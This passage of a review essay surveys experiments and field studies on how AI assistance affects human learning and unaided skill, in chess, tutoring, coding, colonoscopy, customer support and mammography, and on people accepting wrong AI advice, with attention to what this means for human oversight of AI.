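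By the end of the trial, players without the button had improved by 64% and players with it by 30%, according to Poulidis's own account in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the gap remained when the researchers tested the players again some weeks later.

Players who had the button did better in their training games at first, but the others eventually caught up. Players with the button also used it more over time, going from about five requests per game in the first week to 11 in the last, when they were asking for the answer every three or four moves.

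They knew this was bad for them. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When asked what training they would want in future, 40% of the players with the button chose no tips at all, the most popular answer. This fits Fudenberg and Levine's model, in which merely having a shortcut available can leave people worse off.

The players with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made training less rewarding. Playing fewer games explains part of the gap, but probably not most of it. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%. The other 19 points of the gap would have to come from learning less in each game.

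Poulidis attributes this to requests for help in positions that were difficult for the player but within reach. Requests in very easy or impossibly hard positions made little difference. The researchers didn't control when players asked for help, so this finding is less secure than the overall gap. It makes sense, though, because asking for help takes away useful practice mainly when the player could have found the move with effort.

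Expertise did not protect players' learning, because advanced players over-relied on the button as much as beginners did. The harm was smaller for more motivated players (those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial), but even the most motivated learned less with the button than without it.

Both groups improved at chess, so the trial doesn't show that the button made anyone worse. Glessmer notes that both groups improved more than club members who hadn't taken part, but that comparison wasn't randomised, and the members who stayed out may have been less keen. The main result is lost learning rather than deskilling, since the players with the button missed about half of what they could have gained.

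Both groups also received tips that something important was happening in a position, and the players had to work out the rest themselves. An AI critic could similarly point to a suspicious paragraph without saying what is wrong with it.

### Practice scores that don't carry over

The chess trial had no randomly chosen group that trained without AI, but an earlier experiment did. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Knowledge at Wharton describes three groups, totalling nearly 1,000 students. One practised with GPT Base, a chat program much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

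GPT Base improved performance in the practice sessions by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%, according to a summary of the trial, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. When the students lost access to the programs, those who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. Bastani and colleagues conclude that these students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". Students who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss.

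One program harmed students' unaided skill, and the other more than doubled practice performance without a matching gain on the exam. A school that looked only at practice scores would have rated both a success. These results are the clearest demonstration so far that accuracy with AI can rise while unaided skill falls.

GPT Tutor withheld answers and drew on what teachers knew about the problems, while GPT Base did neither, so the trial can't show which difference protected the students. A company that only told its chatbot to give hints might not get the same result.

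### Worse at the task, or less willing to try

Students who have relied on an AI might do badly without it because they missed out on practice or because they became less willing to make an effort. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to measure both effects in three experiments with 1,222 paid online participants.

In the first two experiments, people solved fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3 and building up to three-step ones. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution just by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, the sidebar disappeared without warning and everyone got three more problems. They could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay. The third experiment used reading-comprehension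 questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

The table shows what happened on the last three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI / without AI | Skipped after AI / without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

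The first version almost certainly exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but nearly everyone could solve three with GPT-5's help. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it. The exclusions therefore removed many of the weakest people from the group without AI but left similar people in the group with it.

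In the second version, they screened people with a short unaided test at the start, and the two groups lost similar shares of their participants. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping was not significant. For fractions, this smaller estimate is more reliable.

In all three experiments, the extra skipping was about half the size of the gap in problems solved. If everyone who gave up because of the AI would otherwise have solved the problem, reduced willingness to try would explain about half of the harm. Some would have got it wrong, so the real share is probably smaller.

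A commenter on Glessmer's post questions whether skipping shows anything about persistence. Participants earned about $3 however long they took, so they had good reason to hurry and little reason to work out fractions in their heads. The pay was the same in both groups, so it can't by itself explain why one group skipped more. But professional reviewers normally have something at stake, so they might not give up so easily.

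Liu and colleagues suggest that people who have just seen an AI finish a task in seconds come to expect that speed, so their own work feels slow. If the same happened to overseers, they might stop checking even though they were still able to. But the experiments can't separate this effect from lost practice, because the people without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 problems by themselves. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes, with the test immediately afterwards, so the effect might have vanished by the next day.

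### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the people with AI how they had used it. Most (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they hadn't used it. On the final problems, the people who had asked for answers solved 65%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% solved by the group that never had AI. People who had asked for answers also skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% for those who had asked for hints.

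These results don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are not. The people who had AI and ignored it practised without help, just like the group with no AI, yet they solved 89%, which was 12 points better. Something other than the AI must account for most of that difference, such as greater ability or determination that the three easy problems at the start didn't detect. People who asked for hints may have differed from people who asked for answers in the same way. Liu and colleagues also say that these comparisons may not show cause and effect.

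The school trial is stronger evidence on this point because the researchers decided which students got hints and which got answers. It supports the same conclusion, although the teachers' input to GPT Tutor complicates it.

### Learning to find faults in code

People solving fractions or choosing chess moves produce their own answers, but an overseer has to examine somebody else's work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) comes closer to testing that. It studies whether programmers who learn with an AI assistant still acquire the skills they need to supervise one.

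The experiment involved 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, one of which was to write a timer that keeps printing while other functions run. Half had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct solutions to both tasks.

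Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The questions covered finding errors, working out what a piece of code does, and understanding the ideas behind the library. A person needs the first two skills to check AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because they considered remembering syntax less important now that AI can supply it.

Programmers who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%, or two grade points. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Using the assistant didn't make programmers significantly faster, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

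The gap was largest on finding errors and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, but they offer a plausible explanation. Both groups read plenty of code during the tasks, but the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them by themselves, so they got more practice at finding faults. If this holds more widely, using AI does the most harm to people's ability to find errors, which is the skill oversight needs most.

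Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted those with AI into six patterns of use:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
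| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who kept asking the AI to check or repair their code scored lowest and were the slowest. They were more involved than the people who had the AI write everything, but they left the AI to find the faults. The two people with the highest scores let the AI write all the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result.

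Each row covers only two to seven people, so these averages could easily change in a larger study. People also chose their own way of working, so the best scorers may have been the most curious to begin with. The overall difference between the two groups is more reliable because assignment was random, though the experiment was small and the quiz came straight after the tasks.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble stopping the no-AI group from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of that group used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. They then switched recruitment services and checked the screen recordings. Liu and colleagues also asked online participants not to use outside AI, and some may have used it anyway.

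GPT-4o is far less capable than the coding agents of late 2026, which can complete a whole project from one instruction. Shen and Tamkin didn't test such agents, but they expect them to harm learning more, because composing a question at least makes people think about the problem.

### Students who learned more with a chatbot

Unrestricted AI has generally harmed learning in the experiments so far, but *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite in an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States.

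Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on that topic. Half the computer rooms provided ChatGPT and allowed any other AI, while the other half banned AI. Proctors watched all the rooms. The students then took a short test without help. About a week later, they came back for another test and another essay, again without help.

Students with access to AI got 63% of the questions right on the first test, compared with 56% for students without it. The difference was 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 61% of the group without AI. A week later, the AI group was still about five points ahead. In their second essays, they also wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question.

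These gains are modest. The students with AI answered about a third of a question more on the first test, which had five questions, and half a question more on the second, which had ten. More of them also broke the rules on the first test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could explain up to a third of the gain there.

Contractor and Reyes used a language model to sort the chat logs by how students had used the chatbot. In about half, the AI explained things or otherwise worked with the student, and in about a third it did the work for the student. Both groups beat the students without AI on the first test. Students who had the AI do the work also handed in much better first essays, but that advantage had disappeared a week later, when they had to write on their own. Their lead on the test had also shrunk enough that it could have been due to chance. Students who had asked for explanations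 kept more of their lead.

These groups are self-selected, like the ones in the fractions experiment. But the average effect of access was positive, and it doesn't depend on how anyone sorted the logs.

The results may differ partly because the Middlebury students were learning facts and ideas, whereas the schoolchildren and programmers were practising a procedure. An explanation of carbon capture contains much of what a student needs for a test on the subject, but an explanation of someone else's solution to an equation helps less with solving the next one. With ChatGPT available, students also spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, which are good ways to prepare for a test of knowledge.

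Students with AI also couldn't leave early, and they spent about as long learning as the others did. In ordinary coursework, many students use AI to finish sooner, so Contractor and Reyes don't claim that widespread AI use will increase learning overall. The chess players, by contrast, could decide how much to practise, and the ones with the button practised less.

Another experiment challenges the idea that people should have to work alone first. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students had 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. Some had only the text, some also had an AI tutor from the start, and some got the tutor only after ten minutes of reading. The tutor drew its answers from the course material.

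The researchers predicted that the delay would help. Instead, students who had the tutor throughout beat the text-only group by 0.34 standard deviations. Students who had to wait for the tutor beat the text-only group by 0.13, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two AI groups had a p-value of 0.066, so the experiment doesn't prove that waiting is harmful, but it doesn't support the prediction that waiting is better.

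Students with constant access used the tutor sparingly at first and more as they went on. Students who had to wait sent it many long questions as soon as it became available, which may have interrupted their reading. The benefits went mainly to students who knew less at the start and to those who said they rarely procrastinated or sought distractions. This resembles the chess trial, where motivation gave some protection but skill did not.

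The two trials offered very different kinds of help, which may explain why their results on unlimited access seem to conflict. The chess button gave players the answer to the problem they were practising on. Fischer and colleagues' tutor could explain the textbook, but the students had no exercises it could do for them. They still had to understand and remember the material, and the test measured whether they did.

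### New ideas for grandmasters

Most of these experiments taught people things that many others already knew. Someone overseeing a superhuman AI might have to learn things that nobody knows yet. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues tried to teach such things to four chess grandmasters, using AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman by playing against itself.

The work had two stages. The researchers first had to find something to teach.

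1. They looked inside AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that distinguish the line of play it prefers from a weaker one. They treated each such pattern as a possible concept.

2. They kept concepts that another neural network could learn from examples, and that seemed to add something to what human games already contain.

3. For each remaining concept, they chose positions that showed it clearly, and turned them into puzzles.

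They then tested whether the grandmasters could learn from the puzzles.

1. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles without help, which gave a baseline score.

2. They saw the same puzzles again, this time with the line of play that AlphaZero had calculated.

3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts, and the researchers compared the scores with the baseline.

Chess teachers already do something similar when they give students a set of puzzles on one theme. The grandmasters received no explanation in words, so they had to work out from AlphaZero's moves what the positions had in common, much as Go professionals do with KataGo.

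All four did better on the new puzzles than on the original ones. The new puzzles contained different positions, so remembering the answers can't explain the improvement. This is the most direct experimental evidence that leading experts can learn an idea from a superhuman AI and apply it without the AI.

The evidence is thin, however. Each grandmaster saw between 36 and 48 puzzles. If about half of them came after the lesson, and a player solved about half of those, chance alone could easily change the player's score by 15 percentage points between the two sets. There was also no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between, so we can't rule out that the later puzzles happened to be easier, or that the players got used to this style of puzzle.

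As in the Go studies, the engine that taught the players also provided the standard for correct moves. This is a small problem in chess, because AlphaZero's results against other programs show that its moves are good, but it would be a serious one if nobody could check the AI teacher's judgement.

Schut and colleagues also selected concepts that could be taught to another neural network, so their success doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's skill a person could learn. A great deal of it may be impossible to convey through examples.

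### What the learner still has to do

Taken together, the experiments don't show that AI is generally bad for learning. Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The results ranged widely. Bastani and colleagues' students lost 0.19 after using GPT Base, while students in other trials who practised with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance gained between 0.21 and 0.26. Some researchers compared AI with another kind of teaching rather than with no help, so the average is only a rough guide.

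The good results differ from the bad ones most clearly in whether learners still did for themselves what they were later tested on. The chess button chose the move, GPT Base solved the equation, and the coding assistant wrote the program and fixed its errors, so the AI did the part that learners needed to practise. GPT Tutor, the chess alerts and the economics tutor gave information or direction and left that part to learners.

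This explains the results better than whether the AI was restricted. Contractor and Reyes' students could use ChatGPT however they liked and still learned more on average, and Fischer and colleagues' students did no better when they had to wait. But leaving the choice to the learner is risky when the AI can do the whole exercise. The chess players pressed the button more every week, even though they wanted to improve and knew that it was hurting them.

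An AI can also help by choosing the exercises. Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung and colleagues compared two versions of an AI tutor in a high-school Python course (Knowledge at Wharton, *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn*). One adjusted the order and difficulty of the problems to each student, and the other gave everyone the same sequence. Students with the adaptive version scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten final exam, according to AEI's *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*. They had spent longer on the problems, made more attempts, and asked the chatbot better questions, though they hadn't solved more problems or harder ones.

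A tool designed to help students learn doesn't necessarily do so. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a tool that guides students in how they ask an AI for help. Students gained 1.9 points on a knowledge test with the tool and 1.2 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. They still felt that the tool had helped them. One said that with ChatGPT they would have just pasted in the code and pasted back the response.

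By this rule, if people who judge AI need to be able to find errors, the AI has to leave some of the error-finding to them, even when it would do it better. None of the experiments tested this with people whose job was to judge an AI. The experiments measured how well people worked alone, but not whether they rejected wrong advice when they used the AI again.

Few of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens to a working person over a career. The fractions, coding and economics experiments each took about 75 minutes or less. Contractor and Reyes followed their students for a week, and they found only two other experiments that measured retention, one after a day and one after a week. Poulidis and his co-authors are among the few exceptions, with 12 weeks of training and a follow-up some weeks later.

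A longer study suggests that the delay may matter. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports that six months after students began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18%, while their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Their entrance exam results fell by a similar amount, but the full drop took about two years to appear. The students weren't assigned to use AI, so those who turned to it may already have been losing interest in their studies. The researchers also relied on students' own reports of when they started. If AI did cause the decline, though, an experiment lasting a few weeks would have missed most of the drop in entrance exam results.

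## Skill in clinics, call centres and offices after AI arrives

Researchers can study workplaces to see what happens when already skilled workers start using AI every day. But employers rarely assign AI at random or test their staff without it. The best-known study of skill loss at work took place in Polish clinics that switched an AI system on for some days and off for others.

### Colonoscopy on days without AI

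In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's large intestine to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyze the video and mark possible adenomas. Clinics judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. Because the centres were taking part in a randomised trial, the AI was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those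 done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the system arrived, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it.

Before the AI arrived, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, on days without AI, the rate was 22.4% across 648 colonoscopies. The margin of error for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the cause was a change in the doctors themselves, these experts would have lost skill within about three months.

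### Other explanations for the fall

The detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctors, and nobody knows how many of these patients really had adenomas. The trial's randomisation didn't make patients seen before the AI system arrived comparable to those seen after, because it only determined which days had AI once the system was in place.

A specific reason to think they differed is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. That freed appointments for people on waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may not have been much busier overall, since they were no longer screening, but they may have been seeing different kinds of patients.

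The second group was slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but included more men, which tends to raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall in the detection rate. But they used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the groups probably remained. She also notes that the study has no record of how long doctors spent examining the intestine, which can greatly affect how much they find.

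Detection was also unexpectedly low on AI days. In an earlier randomised trial, the same AI system raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, detection with AI should have been about 34%. It was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate before the system arrived. Patients with fewer adenomas would explain the low rates both with and without AI. Deskilling could also explain them, but only if the doctors had become less thorough even when using AI.

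The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had initially been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, since a centre will probably do worse after an unusually good three months. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

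In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have reallocated their skills rather than simply lost them. A doctor who can count on AI to spot growths might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the intestine. They say this becomes dangerous if nobody maintains the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors reply that the study is a way of generating hypotheses, and that better trials must establish whether the effect is real.

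### Later studies of unaided detection

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

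| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level, so the trial found neither learning nor deskilling.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. The less experienced doctors gained an average of about a year and a half of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors are a better comparison with the Polish ones, but the AI didn't improve their detection. Pedersen and colleagues suggest they may have been reluctant to use it, and doctors who mostly ignore an AI have little chance to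 become dependent on it. The margin of error for this group ranges from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two.

Another difference between the studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. A doctor used to waiting for a box on the screen might search less carefully on a day without one, then return to old habits after a few weeks. An eye-tracking experiment that both teams cite found that doctors' eyes moved less over the image when AI was running. Overseers would normally keep using AI, so even a lapse that ends when they stop using it could matter a great deal.

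A Japanese study found no decline in doctors' detection rates during continuing exposure to AI. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at one centre where half the examination rooms had AI. In the rooms without it, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, so AI might have slowed their progress without causing a visible decline.

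Adenoma detection may also be the wrong thing to count. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, points out that doctors without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. But patients weren't randomly assigned to rooms, so those examined without AI may have had more cancers to find.

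The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That result is a reason to monitor doctors' unaided skill, but until someone repeats it with comparable patients, it is much too little evidence to conclude that AI generally erodes that skill.

### Better results with AI in breast screening

Doctors can do better with AI even if their unaided skill has declined. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read the images without it, and did not raise more false alarms. In interim results, AI had also cut the reading workload by 44%.

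The trial had better ground truth than the colonoscopy studies because the researchers could count cancers found between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Much of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and it is less certain how many of those would otherwise have caused problems before the next screening.

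The Swedish trial measured accuracy with AI assistance and the Polish study measured skill without it, so their results don't conflict. Neither shows how often doctors reject the AI's mistakes. Researchers have tested that more directly by giving clinicians wrong suggestions.

Deskilling could make an AI look better than it is. In the Polish clinics, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% without it during the same months. That comparison favours the AI, but both rates were below the 28.4% the doctors had achieved before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits because using AI at other times had made doctors in the comparison group worse. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI.

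A study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals largely avoids the problem of deskilled doctors in the comparison group, because that group worked at hospitals that hadn't received the AI devices. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 randomly selected hospitals that got AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. But the study didn't test how well the doctors who got AI would perform without it.

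### When the software went down

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found signs that workers can keep what they learn from AI. The study covered more than 5,000 human customer-support agents at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during each chat, which agents could use, edit or ignore. It had learned from past chats, including what the most successful agents tended to say.

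Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained most. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

Those figures measure assisted performance. But the software sometimes stopped giving suggestions, and the researchers used these outages to test what agents could do alone. Agents who had been using the assistant for some time still dealt with chats faster during outages than before they had it, which suggests they had not only been copying it. This gain was larger among agents who had used the assistant longer and among those who had followed its suggestions closely.

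Outages make a good test because agents couldn't choose when to work without help. But we can't learn much from them about long periods without AI, since an agent may remember useful phrases for an afternoon and forget them within a year. The agents who followed suggestions closely may also have been the keenest to learn anyway.

The result is a partial exception to the pattern in the learning experiments, where people learned least when the AI did the task they would later do themselves. Here the AI wrote the replies and the agents still learned. One likely reason is that customers' problems recur, so an agent who has seen a good answer to a billing question can use it again, much as a Go player can reuse an opening. Agents also find out quickly whether the customer is satisfied, whereas a doctor who misses an adenoma may never know.

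The main limitation for oversight is that the researchers measured how quickly agents handled chats, not whether they noticed wrong suggestions. The assistant also passed on the methods of good human agents, so the study can't show whether workers would learn as well from an AI whose methods no colleague understood.

### What workers say about themselves

Most other evidence from offices is self-reported. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The workers described 936 tasks they had done with it and how much effort they had put into thinking critically. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. The workers also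 said they spent more of their effort checking information and fitting the AI's answers into their work.

This doesn't show that AI weakened anyone's thinking. People may trust the AI most on tasks where it is reliable, and sensibly check its work on them less. The survey also asked about effort, not skill. An experienced editor might put little effort into checking a simple letter and still find every mistake in it.

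*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey doesn't establish whether they are losing skills, because people can worry about a loss that hasn't happened or fail to notice a real one.

People don't reliably judge AI's effect on their performance, even when somebody is measuring it. In the veterans' study, 40% of the doctors surveyed at hospitals with AI thought it had made no difference to their detection rate. Detection rose by about four points across their hospitals, though some of these doctors may have been right about their own rate. If doctors can miss an improvement of that size, they could presumably miss an equal decline.

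Self-reports are more useful for learning why people stop checking. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted an AI's work without evaluating it carefully. They checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had been doing well. Some did this deliberately, while others realised only later, including one who found that the AI had cited an article that didn't exist. Several kept approving the AI's actions and asking it for fixes without examining what it had done, so an employer who counted their clicks would have thought they were paying attention.

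### Confident approval of faulty code

Dissanayake and colleagues then tested oversight directly by giving 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it contained a fault that the check didn't detect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the check did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

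Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 undetected faults for which the researchers had results, or 39%. They had nearly always done some checking of their own, but it often went wrong before they reached a fix:

| Stage reached | Faults, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
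| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two by reading and editing the code directly.) In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants had to think of a useful test and understand its result, which five of them failed to do.

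Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning that they had missed a fault. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed one. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. People who found one fault and missed the other generally gave themselves a higher thoroughness rating for the task where they found the fault. But a person with high ratings overall hadn't necessarily checked more than someone with low ones. A company could therefore learn something from changes in one reviewer's thoroughness ratings, but shouldn't use them to compare reviewers.

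Programming skill seemed to help. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the undetected faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. This supports the assumption that unaided skill helps people catch an AI's errors, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not clearly better at finding the agents' mistakes.

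After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. The share of undetected faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks. Their average confidence hardly changed.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a task with a fault that the automatic check missed came straight after a task that had failed the check, participants fixed the fault in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. Only six people provided those 11 cases, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. If the difference is real, an AI that is usually right could undo the effect of a warning almost at once.

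The experiment shows poor oversight, but it can't show that AI caused a decline, because the researchers didn't know how well the participants had checked code before they used AI. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted trying less hard as a result. Professional reviewers might take more care, but they would also have to check much larger programs.

### When workplaces preserve skill

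The study of customer-support agents is the best evidence that people can keep skills they gain from AI at work, though it can't separate the effects of recurring problems, quick feedback and methods borrowed from good colleagues. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors improved with AI but showed no clear lasting gain, which suggests that having something to learn isn't enough to make the gain last.

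Skill seems to be most at risk when a system takes over a task completely for years. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated software, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The Polish doctors had used AI for far less time, and they still performed the whole procedure on days without it. If their fall in detection was real, reduced attention is therefore a more likely cause than lost knowledge. Practising without the AI might do little to improve attention if people relax whenever they expect it to return.

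Some lost skills may no longer be needed. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive who once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Surgeons can now deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. An overseer's skill is harder to give up because the overseer has to check the new technology itself.

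None of these workplace studies randomly assigned people to work with AI and then tracked both their unaided skill and how often they caught the AI's errors, so the studies can't establish whether people who work with AI for years become better or worse at supervising it.

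## Experiments on following wrong AI advice

Several recent experiments have deliberately given people wrong advice to measure how often they catch it, as LaCour and colleagues did with their calculator. The advice came, or seemed to come, from chatbots and diagnostic software.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Sometimes a judge should decline to give a verdict. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do so. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer.

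The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably make something up. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. After the first experiment, they stopped querying it live and showed people wrong answers it had already given.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the recorded answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

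The last three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the final experiment, the AI's answer appeared beside every question without anyone asking for it:

| | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
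| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| AI, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Across the experiments without money at stake, people with AI were correct 9.2% of the time, and people without it 27.5%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI were also far more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 for people without it. With money at stake, the gap was smaller, but AI still nearly doubled confidence, from 38 to 74.

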